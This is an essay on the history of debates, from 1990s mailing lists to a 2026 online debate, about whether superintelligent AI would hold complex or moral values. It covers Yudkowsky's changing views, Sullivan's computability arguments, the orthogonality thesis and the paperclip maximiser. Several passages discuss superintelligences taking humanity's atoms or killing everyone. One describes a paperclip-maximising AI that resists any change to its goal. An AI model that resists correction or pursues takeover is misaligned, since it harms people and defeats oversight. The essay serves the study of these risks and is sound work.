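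The argument from a clean slate has a similar gap. Its first step is the assumption that some goal has positive value, which is what a reasoner without goals would most need to establish. Even if such a goal might exist, searching for it could be a mistake. The unknown goal might be to leave the planets undisturbed, in which case a Power that dismantled Mercury to build computers for the search would already have failed.

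### "Meaning of whose life?"

Sullivan attacked a different part of the theory. Yudkowsky had written that there were plenty of reasons why the Meaning of Life should be the same for every observer. On 3 December, Sullivan asked whose life he meant, and who was doing the valuing. Sullivan valued his own life at roughly infinity and a million strangers at "somewhat low", and he presumed that the strangers felt the same way about him. He wrote that the meaning of a chicken's life, to him, was to feed him. The arrival of Powers would not lower the value he placed on his own life, he argued, but he could not infer from this how much Powers would value it.

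Yudkowsky gave two answers that evening. He argued first that a goal that depends on no other goal should not depend on the observer, just as a First Cause would depend on nothing. He also argued that even if the Meaning of Life turned out to be a private experience such as pleasure, its justification would apply to everyone, as a correct explanation of consciousness must apply to all minds.

The first answer confuses a value's independence from further goals with its independence from the mind that holds it. My dislike of itching may serve no further goal, but it still depends on my being a creature that itches. So even if a chain of reasons ends somewhere, it may end in different places for different minds.

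The second answer is right in one sense. The principle that every creature ought to seek its own pleasure applies to all minds alike, so in that sense it is perfectly symmetrical between observers. Yet two foxes who both follow it will fight over one chicken, and the chicken will resist them both. To conclude that disputes would never start, Yudkowsky needed the stronger principle that pleasure is worth promoting wherever it occurs, which would give all three animals the same goal. The comparison with consciousness doesn't support this stronger principle, because a theory of consciousness can apply to my mind and yours without giving me any reason to care what happens in yours.

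Yudkowsky's argument also depended on there being only one self-justifying goal. Another correspondent complained that he kept writing "the Meaning of Life" as if there could be only one. On 31 December, Yudkowsky replied that he had already explained at length how a self-justifying goal system differs from an evolved set of priorities, and that repeating himself would not help. He did not address whether there could be more than one such goal. If two goals justified themselves, one Power might settle on the first and another on the second, or a single Power might adopt both and have to trade them off.

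### Seeing a reason and acting on it

Even if there is exactly one such goal and every sufficiently intelligent mind would recognise it, we still need a reason to think that these minds would pursue it. *Moral internalism* is the view that anyone who recognises that she ought to do something must be at least somewhat motivated to do it. Yudkowsky needed a stronger claim, because in his Powers this motivation had to outweigh every other motivation.

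Yudkowsky's own theory counts against him here, because it describes value and justification as stored separately in the mind. When Clark asked why he would do things he didn't want to do, Yudkowsky answered that they were justified. He reported that goals he considered highly justified often had negative values in his mind, "for no real reason", so he had to choose which to follow. He wrote that his mind was tuned to follow the values, and that he tried to "hack it up" to follow the justifications instead.

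People often know what they ought to do and don't do it. A student who is sure she ought to revise for an exam may clean the kitchen instead. If she does revise, it's partly because she cares about doing what she has most reason to do, as Yudkowsky plainly did a great deal. A Power that didn't care could work out the Meaning of Life, correctly recognise it as the most justified goal there is, and still go on collecting bottle caps. Its designers could build it to follow justifications, but then its good behaviour would be due partly to the design, and intelligence alone would not guarantee it.

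I think this is the weakest step in the theory, and the one Yudkowsky later rejected most explicitly. In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, published by Econlib (2016), he said that AIs are not automatically nice and that moral internalism is false.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

The change took several years. In December 1998 Yudkowsky was still defending the link between superintelligence and morality against Bostrom's doubts. In January 1999 he told the list that nobody knew what the objective morality was. He wrote that he "ain't got a clue" himself and was building superintelligences to find out.

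By 1997 he also had an argument that building one was the right thing to do even for a person who doubted that life had any meaning. He reconstructed it years later in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. Let p be the probability that life is meaningful, and let d be how much better it is, in that case, to build a superintelligence than not to. If life is meaningless, all outcomes are equally good and the difference is zero. The expected gain from building is then

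p × d + (1 − p) × 0 = p × d

which is positive whenever d is, however small p may be. So we should ignore the possibility that life is meaningless and get on with building.

Yudkowsky warned that he was reconstructing this argument from memory and would not reread his old writings. But his posts support his account, because the remark about spare atoms briefly makes the same argument, that if life has no meaning, the Powers destroy nothing of value when they destroy us.

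Yudkowsky later found many mistakes in the argument. He had treated utility as a substance that outcomes contain, with zero standing for meaninglessness. But only differences in utility matter, so the calculation works just as well if every outcome has a utility of 100. He had also thought of "should" as an essence that compels any mind that deduces it. This let him assume, without noticing, that an argument able to move every possible mind would be the same thing as what humans mean by "right".

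He had also replied to the old objection that an "ought" can come only from another "ought". By the same logic, he argued, a cause can come only from another cause, so nothing could exist. Since things do exist, he reasoned, there must be some way around the problem. He grouped morality with consciousness and existence as three "hard problems" that were probably beyond human minds and might require new physics, and he saw this as one more reason to build a superintelligence. He later concluded that people can't make clever plans around something that fundamentally confuses them.

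In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky recalls first seeing a problem with this argument in 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them *even if life is meaningless*. He thought in particular of Brian Atkins, who was funding his institute and would presumably rather stay alive in either case. The formula can then no longer assign zero to the case where life is meaningless. If building is better by 10 when life is meaningful, people lose 5 by it when life is meaningless, and the probability p that life is meaningful is 0.1, the expected gain is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5, which no longer supports rushing ahead.

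Yudkowsky at first thought this was a minor problem. He started to work out a fallback morality for an AI that failed to deduce one, which made him think about how anybody would write a morality into a machine. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* presented the resulting design, and its abstract describes the features and architecture "required to produce" a benevolent AI. In 2001 he still called this a contingency plan. According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, on Read the Sequences, having a fallback let him admit a 10 percent chance that he had been wrong, then 20 percent, without facing the whole mistake at once. Even in 2002 he thought the original plan might have worked.

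*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) departed from his earlier approach, proposing that the first superintelligence should act on what humankind would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In its simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in a reasonable sense he wants box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people. If his real motive is hatred, and he would be horrified at himself once the hatred faded, then helping him does not include killing Steve.

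In this scheme, a superintelligence still does much of the moral reasoning, but it starts from human brains rather than a blank slate, and agreement is no longer guaranteed. Yudkowsky defined "spread" as the unpredictability of what a person would come to want, "muddle" as the contradictions in those wants, and "distance" as how hard they would be to explain to the person today. If all this made humanity's wishes too chaotic to extrapolate, he wanted the attempt to "fail visibly and safely".

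In 1996 he would have let the Powers decide everything, but he now gave them a new, smaller role. He wrote that people, if extrapolated far enough, may become Powers that their present selves can't understand. He gave the example of an 80 percent chance that these distant selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons that make no sense to us. He thought this was a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

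### The complexity of human values

If a machine can't deduce the right goal from nothing, somebody has to supply one, so it matters how hard human values are to write down. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), a paper from the institute Yudkowsky helped found, Muehlhauser and Helm argued that human values are complex and difficult to specify. They defined machine intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are, in a wide range of environments. Nothing in this definition suggests that a highly intelligent machine would be open to moral argument.

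They asked readers to imagine a genie that will return in fifty years, take whatever moral principles it is given, and enforce them literally throughout the universe. The genie might maximise pleasure by filling space with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating one blissful moment. If its instruction were to minimise human suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone. Most people would be appalled by both results, which is decent evidence that neither principle states everything they value. It is weaker evidence that a correct statement would have to be long, because philosophers may not have found a short one yet.

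Muehlhauser and Helm then cited a psychology experiment in which researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The researchers then handed each man his chosen photograph and asked for his reasons, but sometimes they secretly swapped it for the other one. Few of the men noticed, and the rest readily explained a choice they had never made. One said he liked the woman's smile, though the woman he had picked looked solemn. The experiment shows that people are bad at reporting their preferences, but a creature with one very simple final goal could be just as bad at it.

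Their evidence from neuroscience bears more directly on complexity. The brain values things through at least two processes, one that repeats whatever has been rewarded before and one that pictures outcomes and plans for them. It may also combine separate values for many properties of the same object, and these values shift with attention and a sense of ownership. But some of this complexity looks like interference that people would happily do without. If a man prefers a mug just because he is looking at it, his choices become harder to predict, but he might deny that this effect is part of what he values.

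Muehlhauser and Helm more or less accepted this. They suggested that if people could reflect fully and revise their own desires, their values might become simpler, and asked whether anyone free to choose his preferences would still demand regular doses of ice cream. They also suggested that the planning system may contain a fairly consistent set of preferences that habit prevents people from acting on. One can therefore consistently hold that present human values are complex and that a wiser human being would have simpler ones.

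The thesis is also only about human beings. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Muehlhauser called what humans want "complex and fragile", and in the same message described a superhuman machine whose only final goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers. The two ideas are consistent as long as intelligence does not make values complex.

### The former list members in 2026

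Goertzel, who was once head of research at Yudkowsky's institute, still disagrees. In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, he replied to the book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that superintelligence will kill everyone. He granted that a mind of any intelligence could in theory have stupid values, but held that in practice certain kinds of minds develop certain kinds of values. He expected a mind that improves itself to "naturally tend toward complexity, nuance, and relational adaptability". As evidence, he noted that mammals tend to show more warmth than reptiles or earthworms, and humans a broader compassion than most other mammals.

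This combines Sullivan's comparison with animals and some of Yudkowsky's old optimism. But broader compassion need not mean more complex values, since "reduce suffering" is a shorter rule than "reduce suffering among my relatives and the people who have done me favours". In *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*, Clark (2025) remembered being on a mailing list with both men in the late 1990s and agreed with almost everything in Goertzel's reply.

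On 9 January 2026, Yudkowsky debated Max More, Anders Sandberg and the futurist Natasha Vita-More online. In her invitation, *AI and Human Change*, Vita-More (2025) described the four of them as longtime friends and said the conversation was not meant to end in consensus. On the website of her Human+ AI Project, she objected that Yudkowsky's best-known example, a machine that turns everything into paperclips, assumes rigid goals and leaves out the feedback and oversight that shape real systems.

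According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer openly sides with the transhumanists, Yudkowsky now regards Friendly AI as a failed project. Developers build systems whose workings they cannot inspect, and he thinks it is nearly impossible to give such systems the right goals. He also made Clemmensen's old point that an AI without malice might still want people's atoms for something else. In 1996, Yudkowsky was confident that the Powers would have a good reason to leave those atoms alone.

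The debate came closest to the old dispute about complexity in an exchange reported in Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary whose quotations call for some caution. More asked why several AIs with different origins and training would all turn against humanity, and why they wouldn't make trade-offs. Yudkowsky replied that a machine with "a thousand objectives, none of which is friendly to you" would look to you just like a machine with one. He said that Bill Gates wants many different things but still won't give you a billion dollars. This reply also answers Forste, who had hoped in 1996 that a mind with enough projects would be safe.

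Sandberg offered evolution as a counterexample. Natural selection optimised only for the spread of genes, yet it "totally lost control" of humans, who are far richer than that one criterion would suggest. He suggested that AIs might outgrow their makers' intentions in the same way. Yudkowsky did not want to rely on that, because nature is horrifying as well as wonderful. He had more hope for making humans smarter, because many of them start out friendly and other people can check whether they stay that way.

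## The view that human minds are already near a ceiling

Sullivan doubted that Powers would be more ethically complex than people, because he doubted that their minds would differ in kind from ours. He expected them to be much faster and more inventive, but thought that a person could in principle understand whatever they came up with. He first told the list on 1 December 1996 that he was leaning toward a vague notion of self-aware universal Turing machines. A *universal Turing machine* is an idealised computer that can run any program any other computer can run. He thought that if human minds were like that, the Singularity would lose its philosophical point but keep some of its practical one. He added that a child born a few thousand years ago would presumably be no different from our own children if we raised it today.

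Two days later he explained the idea with three programming languages from Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979).

### BlooP, FlooP and GlooP

In BlooP, short for "bounded loop", a program must set the maximum number of repetitions before it starts a loop. BlooP programs can multiply, compute factorials and test whether a number is prime. Since every loop has a limit, every program eventually stops.

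FlooP, short for "free loop", removes the limit. A FlooP program can keep searching until it finds its target, so it may run forever if there isn't one. But FlooP can compute anything that any known computer can, including some things that BlooP can't.

BlooP can't compute every function that always has an answer. For example, we can number all the BlooP programs that take one whole number and return another, then define a function that takes n, runs program n on the input n, and adds 1 to the answer. This function always has an answer, because BlooP programs always stop. But no BlooP program computes it. If program 57 did, its answer to the input 57 would have to be one more than itself. A FlooP program can compute this function, because FlooP programs can run any BlooP program and then add 1.

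The same trick doesn't lead beyond FlooP. A FlooP program that ran program n on n and added 1 would never finish when given its own number. It would start running itself, that copy would do the same, and so on, so there would be no answer to contradict. GlooP is Hofstadter's name for a language that would exceed FlooP as FlooP exceeds BlooP, and as far as anyone knows, it doesn't exist. The *Church–Turing thesis* holds that a universal machine can carry out every step-by-step procedure. Nobody can strictly prove this, because "step-by-step procedure" is an informal idea, but every general model of computation proposed so far fits the thesis.

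### Where Sullivan placed human beings

Yudkowsky had described himself as an incomplete human and said he felt awe when reading Hofstadter's book. Sullivan used this against him by casting him as BlooP, who admired the distance between himself and FlooP and extrapolated from it to a far more powerful GlooP. Sullivan cast himself as FlooP, who didn't believe in GlooP. He admitted that GlooP might exist beyond his imagination and that he didn't know enough mathematics to follow a proof either way. But he objected that a curve rising from damaged minds to healthy ones "could plateau at some universal point."

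Sullivan stated his conclusion in two terms from Yudkowsky: what a mind can invent and what it can comprehend. He thought that Powers would find answers that we never could in a practical length of time, but that we could still understand those answers, "at least in theory at worst." Similarly, most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but anybody can check that 83 × 97 works.

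Sullivan was willing to call this a Singularity. He would also use the term if someone turned the Earth into grey goo, made the goo into a new brain for himself and used it to solve one particular deal of the card game FreeCell, although every part of that story is comprehensible.

The analogy weakens the extrapolation from animals. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow any list of instructions, which a dog can't do however much time it has. A mind can acquire this ability only once, so if it is what separates human minds from animal minds, the step from dogs to people is a poor guide to the step from people to Powers.

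### The Perceptual Transcend

In *Sites* (1996), a message of 18 November, Yudkowsky announced an essay meant to drive home the "utter incomprehensibility" of beings smarter than humans. He quoted from it when he answered Sullivan on the evening of 3 December.

Yudkowsky described minds as building semantic structures out of primitives. A *Perceptual Transcend* occurs when the structures of one generation become the primitives of the next. The later minds find anything the earlier ones could invent obvious, and anything they could comprehend obvious in retrospect. Learning to read is a small step of this kind, since a five-year-old works through the letters c, a and t while an adult just sees the word. Yudkowsky thought that after one Perceptual Transcend a mind would perceive the whole of human knowledge at once, as we take in a picture.

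He thought this would be fairly easy to engineer with "a hell of a lot of computing power". He left open whether such a mind would also have new ways of combining concepts, but argued that it could be a Power even if it combined its new primitives in the old ways. In the worst case, all progress would become automatic and nobody would consciously create anything. He doubted that a second Perceptual Transcend would follow the first, because he had thought of the idea in only about thirty seconds and expected Powers to find something better.

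So Yudkowsky's argument did not depend on a GlooP. He accepted that people might be able to simulate a Power's thoughts, but only "through billions of years of labor", and he called equivalence to a Turing machine practically irrelevant. For example, if a Power had a thought that took 10¹⁷ elementary steps and performed them all in one second, a person working through them with pencil and paper at one step per second would need about three billion years.

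Six days later Sullivan replied, "You've just conceded my points, or I've never understood yours." He wrote that a dog's mind that ran for a billion years would still not have had a human thought, because a dog isn't on our level. He said he had only ever denied that Powers would work on a level we utterly cannot comprehend, and that if we could simulate them at all, their level was not beyond us in that sense. He agreed that the equivalence between a person and a brain a thousand kilometres across might not matter in practice.

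By this point Yudkowsky and Sullivan disagreed about little except which fact was important. Yudkowsky's is the important one for anyone who has to decide within days whether to trust a Power's plan, while Sullivan's matters for whether the plan contains anything humans could never understand.

### Simulating a thought and understanding it

Sullivan moved quickly from simulating a thought to understanding it, but the two may differ. A person who spent three billion years working through the Power's thought with a pencil would have carried out every step and might still have no idea what the thought was about.

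A side dispute on the list later that month concerned this difference. James Rogers, a member who had designed simple integrated circuits, said he understood computer arithmetic completely, down to the transistors, and that one could reproduce any computation by arranging pebbles. Clark (1996), in *Singularity Worship*, replied that in that case nobody would understand pebbles. He pointed out that it takes five minutes to write a program that searches for an even number greater than 4 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Nobody knows whether the program would ever stop. Turing proved that no method can determine, for all programs, whether they will stop, so a person can know every rule a program follows and still be unable to say what it will do.

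Clark's standard is too strict for the dispute about Powers, because Powers would fail it too. No mind that works by computation could predict every program, and few people could predict their own next thought. But he was right that knowing the rules is not enough.

The argument returned in July 1998, when Sullivan summarized his view as "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer." Eugene Leitl had objected that he couldn't believe in a superintelligence he could understand to any meaningful extent, because if he could understand it, either it wouldn't be a superintelligence or he would be its peer. This objection makes a superintelligence incomprehensible by definition. Sullivan answered that a mind could be bigger and faster and still be understandable. He compared people to an old 8086 processor trying to break codes that a much later chip generates and changes every day.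 The 8086 would still come to understand the codes, though its understanding would be obsolete by then.

In *Incomprehensible Minds*, Hanson (1998) took Sullivan's side. He argued that if minds as far beyond us as we are beyond ants would be incomprehensible to us, the sciences of mind must have failed badly, because they would lack all the important concepts. Yet he thought those sciences could already describe many kinds of possible minds. He conceded that he had been "seduced" by how general human language and computation seem to be, but he believed enough people with enough time could understand just about anything important.

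The best objection came from Michael Nielsen, who worked on quantum computing. Sullivan had ended an essay with what he called a "very vague thesis", that all undamaged humans and other sentient beings share the same area of comprehensibility. Nielsen agreed that universal machines can all compute the same functions, but said they may need very different resources. An ordinary computer in general needs 2³⁰⁰ numbers to describe the state of 300 *qubits*, the quantum counterpart of bits. That is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If brains are ordinary computers in this respect, no brain could ever follow a quantum computer of that size step by step. Nielsen called the case for quantum computers' advantage plausible but "not watertight".

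A person could therefore simulate the quantum computer "in principle" if that means with unlimited memory, but not if it means with all the memory in the universe. Sullivan's own message that evening included the proviso "Unless we run out of memory."

The next day Nielsen made a point that, on balance, supports Sullivan. An ordinary computer, and presumably a brain, can't efficiently simulate Peter Shor's quantum method for factoring large numbers, yet Shor devised the method and proved that it works. Nielsen compared this to thermodynamics, which gives reliable laws for a gas without tracking each molecule, and suggested looking for similar principles for superintelligences. Simulating something seems to be neither sufficient nor always necessary for understanding it.

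### What an insect can predict about people

Hal Finney's comparison of insects with people, sent to the list in July 1998 and again that September, suggests what such modest knowledge might look like. Finney argued that the butterfly's built-in rule of avoiding large animals works reasonably well, since people do sometimes try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived around people without understanding anything about human society. By analogy, people might correctly predict a few simple things about posthumans without being able to understand most of posthuman mental life. Finney thought that Hanson's reasoning from selection and evolution might provide such predictions.

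The analogy leaves out how insects got their models. Over an enormous number of generations, evolution removed the insects whose models failed. Human models of Powers have not been tested this way. Dodos, for example, had a model that worked well on their island until sailors arrived, whom they didn't know to avoid.

In reply to Finney, Gerhard Kessell-Haak preferred a comparison with chimpanzees, at least for transhumans, who would be closer to us than a superintelligence would be. A caged chimpanzee can partly predict what its keepers will do inside the cage, but it can't begin to understand the deeper concepts that drive them. For example, it may know that a keeper brings fruit in the morning without knowing that he is saving for a house. This comparison bears more directly on the question about values.

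Hanson saw a different weakness in the insect comparison. People usually kill ants because nobody can offer them a cup of syrup for picking up the dust in a chalked area. The ants could do the work, but they can't understand the offer. Humans can understand offers, so a Power that wanted something from us could tell us what it was. We wouldn't learn from this why the Power wanted it, just as ants that understood the offer wouldn't learn why someone wants a clean floor.

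In September Yudkowsky, who had once called smarter beings utterly incomprehensible, answered Finney by listing what he considered the only real questions about superintelligences: whether they would still need atoms, whether they would consider humans valuable, and whether they would upgrade humans by force. All three are simple enough for a person to understand. Yudkowsky saw excellent arguments on both sides of each, and said the arguments changed monthly.

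### From understanding to values

Sullivan argued that since Powers would be in principle on our level, they "needn't be any more ethically complex." This is true as a claim about what is possible, but two minds are on the same level in his sense if they could run the same programs. Their values depend on which programs they actually run, so Powers on our level could still have more complex values than we do.

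The values of a Power could be comprehensible in Sullivan's sense and still be vastly more complex than ours. Given enough memory, a universal machine can run a *utility function* (a rule that gives each outcome a number) of any finite length. An agent that judges outcomes by twenty yes-or-no features, with one weight for each feature and one for every combination of two or more, has 1,048,575 weights. A person reading one weight every five seconds, day and night, would finish in about two months. With forty features there are about 1.1 trillion weights, which would take some 174,000 years to read. A person could still, in principle, follow every part of either function.

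To rule this out, he would have needed a further premise, perhaps that all universal minds end up with values of about the same complexity. Ordinary computers are evidence against that premise, because they are universal apart from their limited memory, yet have no values.

His argument is more successful as a reply to the strong Singularity. If the only reason to expect Powers to have more complex values is that their minds will differ in kind from ours, and they won't, then there is no reason left on that account. The argument doesn't affect the other route to complexity, in which a mind that foresees more consequences finds more conflicts among its goals and needs more trade-offs to settle them. That process requires only more of the foresight people already have, so it can happen without GlooP.

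The Perceptual Transcend complicates the comparison in another way, because a Power might have a single final goal that it states with one of its own primitives. If human minds are universal and Powers work by computation, the goal can also be stated finitely in human terms, as the Power's statement plus a dictionary that explains its concepts. The dictionary might take billions of years to read, so a goal that is simple for the Power could be hopelessly long for us. People have similar goals on a smaller scale. A father who can recognize his daughter in a crowd at a glance wants her in particular to be safe, but a description of her face that excluded every other child would take pages.

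Yudkowsky distinguished ability from goals here. On 4 December, he told another correspondent that smartness is the ability to solve a problem, while ethics is about which problem to solve. In the same message he said he wouldn't be surprised if there were several distinct classes of self-justifying goals. He didn't mention this possibility at the end of the month, when someone complained that he always wrote as if there were only one. His theory of intelligence therefore leaves open how many final goals a Power has, and so does Sullivan's. For example, the man who turned the Earth into a brain to finish a game of FreeCell may have had no other goal.

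## The view that intelligence and values are independent

Nick Bostrom came to think that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so no theory of intelligence could settle what a Power would want. If he is right, a mind could become vastly more intelligent while its values stayed as simple as before.

### The exchange of December 1998

In December 1998 Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, argued with Yudkowsky in a thread called "Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?" Yudkowsky's argument assumed that nobody yet knew what the objective morality was. On 4 December, Bostrom called the argument interesting but unsound, because he thought this assumption was false. The following week Bostrom (1998) wrote that if ethics has objective truths, one of them is very probably that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun. He did not claim that such truths exist.

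Meanwhile, Bostrom and Yudkowsky were discussing what a superintelligence would do about morality. Bostrom thought that if people now alive ought to have the chance to see the world after the Singularity, this should affect how hard anyone pushed for it. Yudkowsky answered that people could leave such questions to the superintelligences, which would follow the same moral reasoning. He admitted that there would be "a REAL problem" if they didn't, but he saw no way to find out except by trying.

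Bostrom was not at all certain that a superintelligence would be moral. He wrote that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked, and he didn't see why a mind should lose the ability to be bad once it passed some threshold of intelligence. He granted that a sufficiently intelligent mind could tell good from bad, but thought the weight it gave to morality in its plans would depend on how altruistic it was. He therefore wanted designers to build strong moral drives into superintelligences, preferably linked to a moral system that valued human survival highly.

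The wicked humans show that intelligence doesn't guarantee goodness, at least within the human range, but they tell us nothing about complexity.

On 6 December, Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". If the designers got the values wrong, or if two of the values conflicted, he would prefer to be as far away as the Magellanic Clouds, which are neighbouring galaxies. He imagined designers who told a machine to preserve human life but defined "human" too rigidly. The machine might keep people alive for billions of years while forbidding them to upload themselves or even to relieve their boredom.

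The example rested on Yudkowsky's view that any mistakes in a mind's initial design would either cancel out or build up as the mind improved itself. He hoped they would cancel out if it was searching for correct answers, but he had no idea where it would end up if it was following values that somebody had written in. He gave built-in values about a 1 percent chance of leading people to "paradise" in a situation where the alternative was extermination.

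Yudkowsky was right that a rule can have appalling consequences that its author never considered. But the machine he proposed, which would seek correct answers, would also need a built-in test of correctness and a built-in reason to act on what it finds. A mistake in either could compound in the same way.

Bostrom (1998) replied the next day that people should define a moral system that puts great value on their own survival and on their gradual change into posthumans, and then give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. He thought they would not have to spell everything out, because a superintelligence could work out what their moral system was and how they meant it to apply to particular cases, even if the system existed only in the way they used words like "good" and "right".

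Bostrom said that people might be doomed if they got it wrong. He thought safeguards could reduce the risk, such as a clause that let humans or their descendants overrule the other laws by democratic decision. Yudkowsky had compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop. Bostrom suggested climbing aboard while it was still moving slowly and getting into the driver's seat. He also thought protecting humans was sensible insurance, even for Yudkowsky, in case human life turned out to have great moral value.

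The reply matters for the question of complexity because it separates the machine's knowledge from its goal. A full statement of what people mean by "good" might run to thousands of pages. On Bostrom's proposal, the machine would work out that statement itself, and its final goal would be to follow it. As the machine became more intelligent, its beliefs about human morality would become more detailed while the goal stayed the same. However, designers might have to install this goal before the machine was intelligent enough to understand it.

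### A mind that wants only paperclips

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2003 conference paper, contains the best-known example of a highly intelligent mind with an apparently simple goal. Bostrom saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence that wanted only to make as many paperclips as possible and would resist any attempt to change that goal. He imagined that a well-meaning team might create one by mistake, and that it would then turn first the Earth and later growing parts of space into paperclip factories. Yudkowsky had mentioned a mind devoted to making endless paperclips on the Extropians list in March 2003, about five months before Bostrom presented the paper, and it isn't clear which of them thought of it first.

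Bostrom also kept his idea from 1998. He wrote that people could ask a superintelligence to help work out what they really intended by a request, or to estimate how they would judge an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time. He thought this was consistent with the paperclip example. A superintelligence can work out what its makers intended, but it will do so for their benefit only if it already wants to help them.

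Many readers have found the example hard to believe because they expect a mind intelligent enough to take over the world to notice that making paperclips is not worthwhile. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon turned this reaction into an argument that because a superintelligence exceeds people in nearly every domain, including ethics, it should be better than people at reconsidering its goals.

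Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, asked what standard the machine would use to reconsider its goal. Suppose it compares making paperclips with preserving ecosystems. Because it still wants only paperclips, it will choose the goal that would lead to more of them, which will nearly always be the one it has. If it switched because ecosystems were worthier, then its goal had all along been something like "make paperclips until you find something better", together with a standard for what counts as better.

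Häggström also pointed out that greater intelligence makes some conclusions harder to reach, such as the false one that the moon is made of green cheese. A machine whose only goal is to win games of Go may likewise not conclude that killing people has negative utility, if "utility" means games won. The argument depends on that definition. Müller and Cannon could insist that killing people is bad in a sense unrelated to Go, and that the machine would know this.

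### The orthogonality thesis and Hume

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the general claim the *orthogonality thesis*. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The name refers to the perpendicular axes of a graph, where a point can move along one axis without moving along the other. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Besides the paperclip maximiser, he imagined superintelligences whose only final goal was to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to calculate the digits of pi for ever.

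The thesis is rooted in David Hume's eighteenth-century theory of motivation, which holds that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. A woman who believes it is raining will take an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry. If Hume was right about moral beliefs too, a mind could learn every moral truth and still need a further desire before it acted on any of them.

Bostrom did not want the thesis to depend on Hume's theory of motivation, which many philosophers reject. He argued that even if some beliefs motivate on their own, a superintelligence might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might be an excellent planner without ever acquiring those beliefs. Its design might even be so alien that nothing in it corresponded to a human belief or desire. Any of these possibilities would be enough to make goals independent of intelligence.

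Bostrom treated the word "rational" similarly. The philosopher Derek Parfit had imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom took no position on that and claimed only that such a man could still be extremely good at planning.

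Dung argued in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that moral internalism, which ties moral judgement to motivation and so offers an apparent way around this, makes no practical difference even if a strong version of it is true. A superintelligence might correctly state that killing is wrong, explain well why, and then turn everybody into paperclips. An internalist would have to conclude that it had not made a genuine moral judgement, because it lacked the necessary motivation, but would not have to conclude that such a machine is impossible or any less intelligent.

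### A rising ceiling and a flat floor

Bostrom qualified the thesis in a way that is directly relevant to the 1996 dispute. He wrote that a very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations, because these would place significant demands on memory.

We can make this more exact with the shortest-program measure of complexity. The shortest description of an agent's values can't be much longer than the agent's whole program, because the program already contains a description of them. An agent with 1,023 arbitrary twelve-digit weights has to store about 12,000 digits, which takes roughly 5 kilobytes, so a machine with 1 kilobyte of memory can't have those values. It could have the values of the agent that likes an odd number of features, which also has 1,023 nonzero weights but needs only one line of code. Memory therefore limits the length of the shortest description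 of an agent's values, but it doesn't limit the number of interactions in the same way.

A system can have a large memory without being intelligent. Bostrom added that a system may not really have a set of motivations unless they affect its decisions, which requires processing power and perhaps some intelligence. For example, a machine might store a million weights but be unable to recognise any of the features they apply to, so the weights would have no effect on what it did.

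Under Bostrom's caveat, a mind's intelligence limits how complex its values can be, and the limit rises with intelligence. But nothing in the thesis requires a more intelligent mind to have more complex values, so even a highly intelligent mind could have very simple ones.

On a graph with intelligence on the horizontal axis and complexity of values on the vertical, an earthworm is in the bottom left corner, just below the ceiling on complexity. A dog is further right and somewhat higher. Humans cluster well above the dog, with Isaac Newton a little to the right of the others and perhaps no higher. The paperclip maximiser is at the far right, near the bottom. A Power with a trillion separate weights could be directly above it.

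This picture fits both of Sullivan's comparisons. Intelligence made it possible for humans to have a wider range of values than animals, but something else, such as social life or culture, may have produced those values. And if ordinary people are already intelligent enough to have far more values than they do, we have no reason to expect a genius to want more things than her neighbour does.

However, fitting both comparisons gives this picture little support, because it would also have fitted geniuses with very complex values or dogs with very simple ones. The fit does show that the two comparisons don't conflict. Somebody can accept everything Sullivan wrote about animals and geniuses and still have no idea where on the right-hand side of the graph a Power would be.

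Even if intelligence sets only a maximum on the complexity of a mind's values, and no minimum, average complexity could still rise with intelligence. If minds at each level of intelligence were spread evenly between zero and the maximum, their average complexity would be half the maximum, and would rise with it, even though greater intelligence never made any particular mind's values more complex. Defenders of the extrapolation can therefore still hope that Powers will have complex values on average. Whether they do depends on how Powers come into existence, which the thesis does not address.

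### Possible minds and likely minds

Bostrom said that the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible. It does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any goal one liked, or that all goals are equally likely. To estimate what a real superintelligence would want, we need to know something about its origin.

Two of Bostrom's methods for predicting a superintelligence's motives lead to different conclusions about how complex its values would be. If it begins as a detailed copy of a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives and keep some of them as it improves, so its values would start out about as complex as ours. If competent designers choose its goal, it will pursue that goal. Bostrom thought that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to create than one with human-like values, which suggests that designers might well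 give it very simple values. He also expected an intelligent alien to be more like us than an AI would be, because evolution would probably have given it motives related to food, injury and offspring, and perhaps a concern for its reputation.

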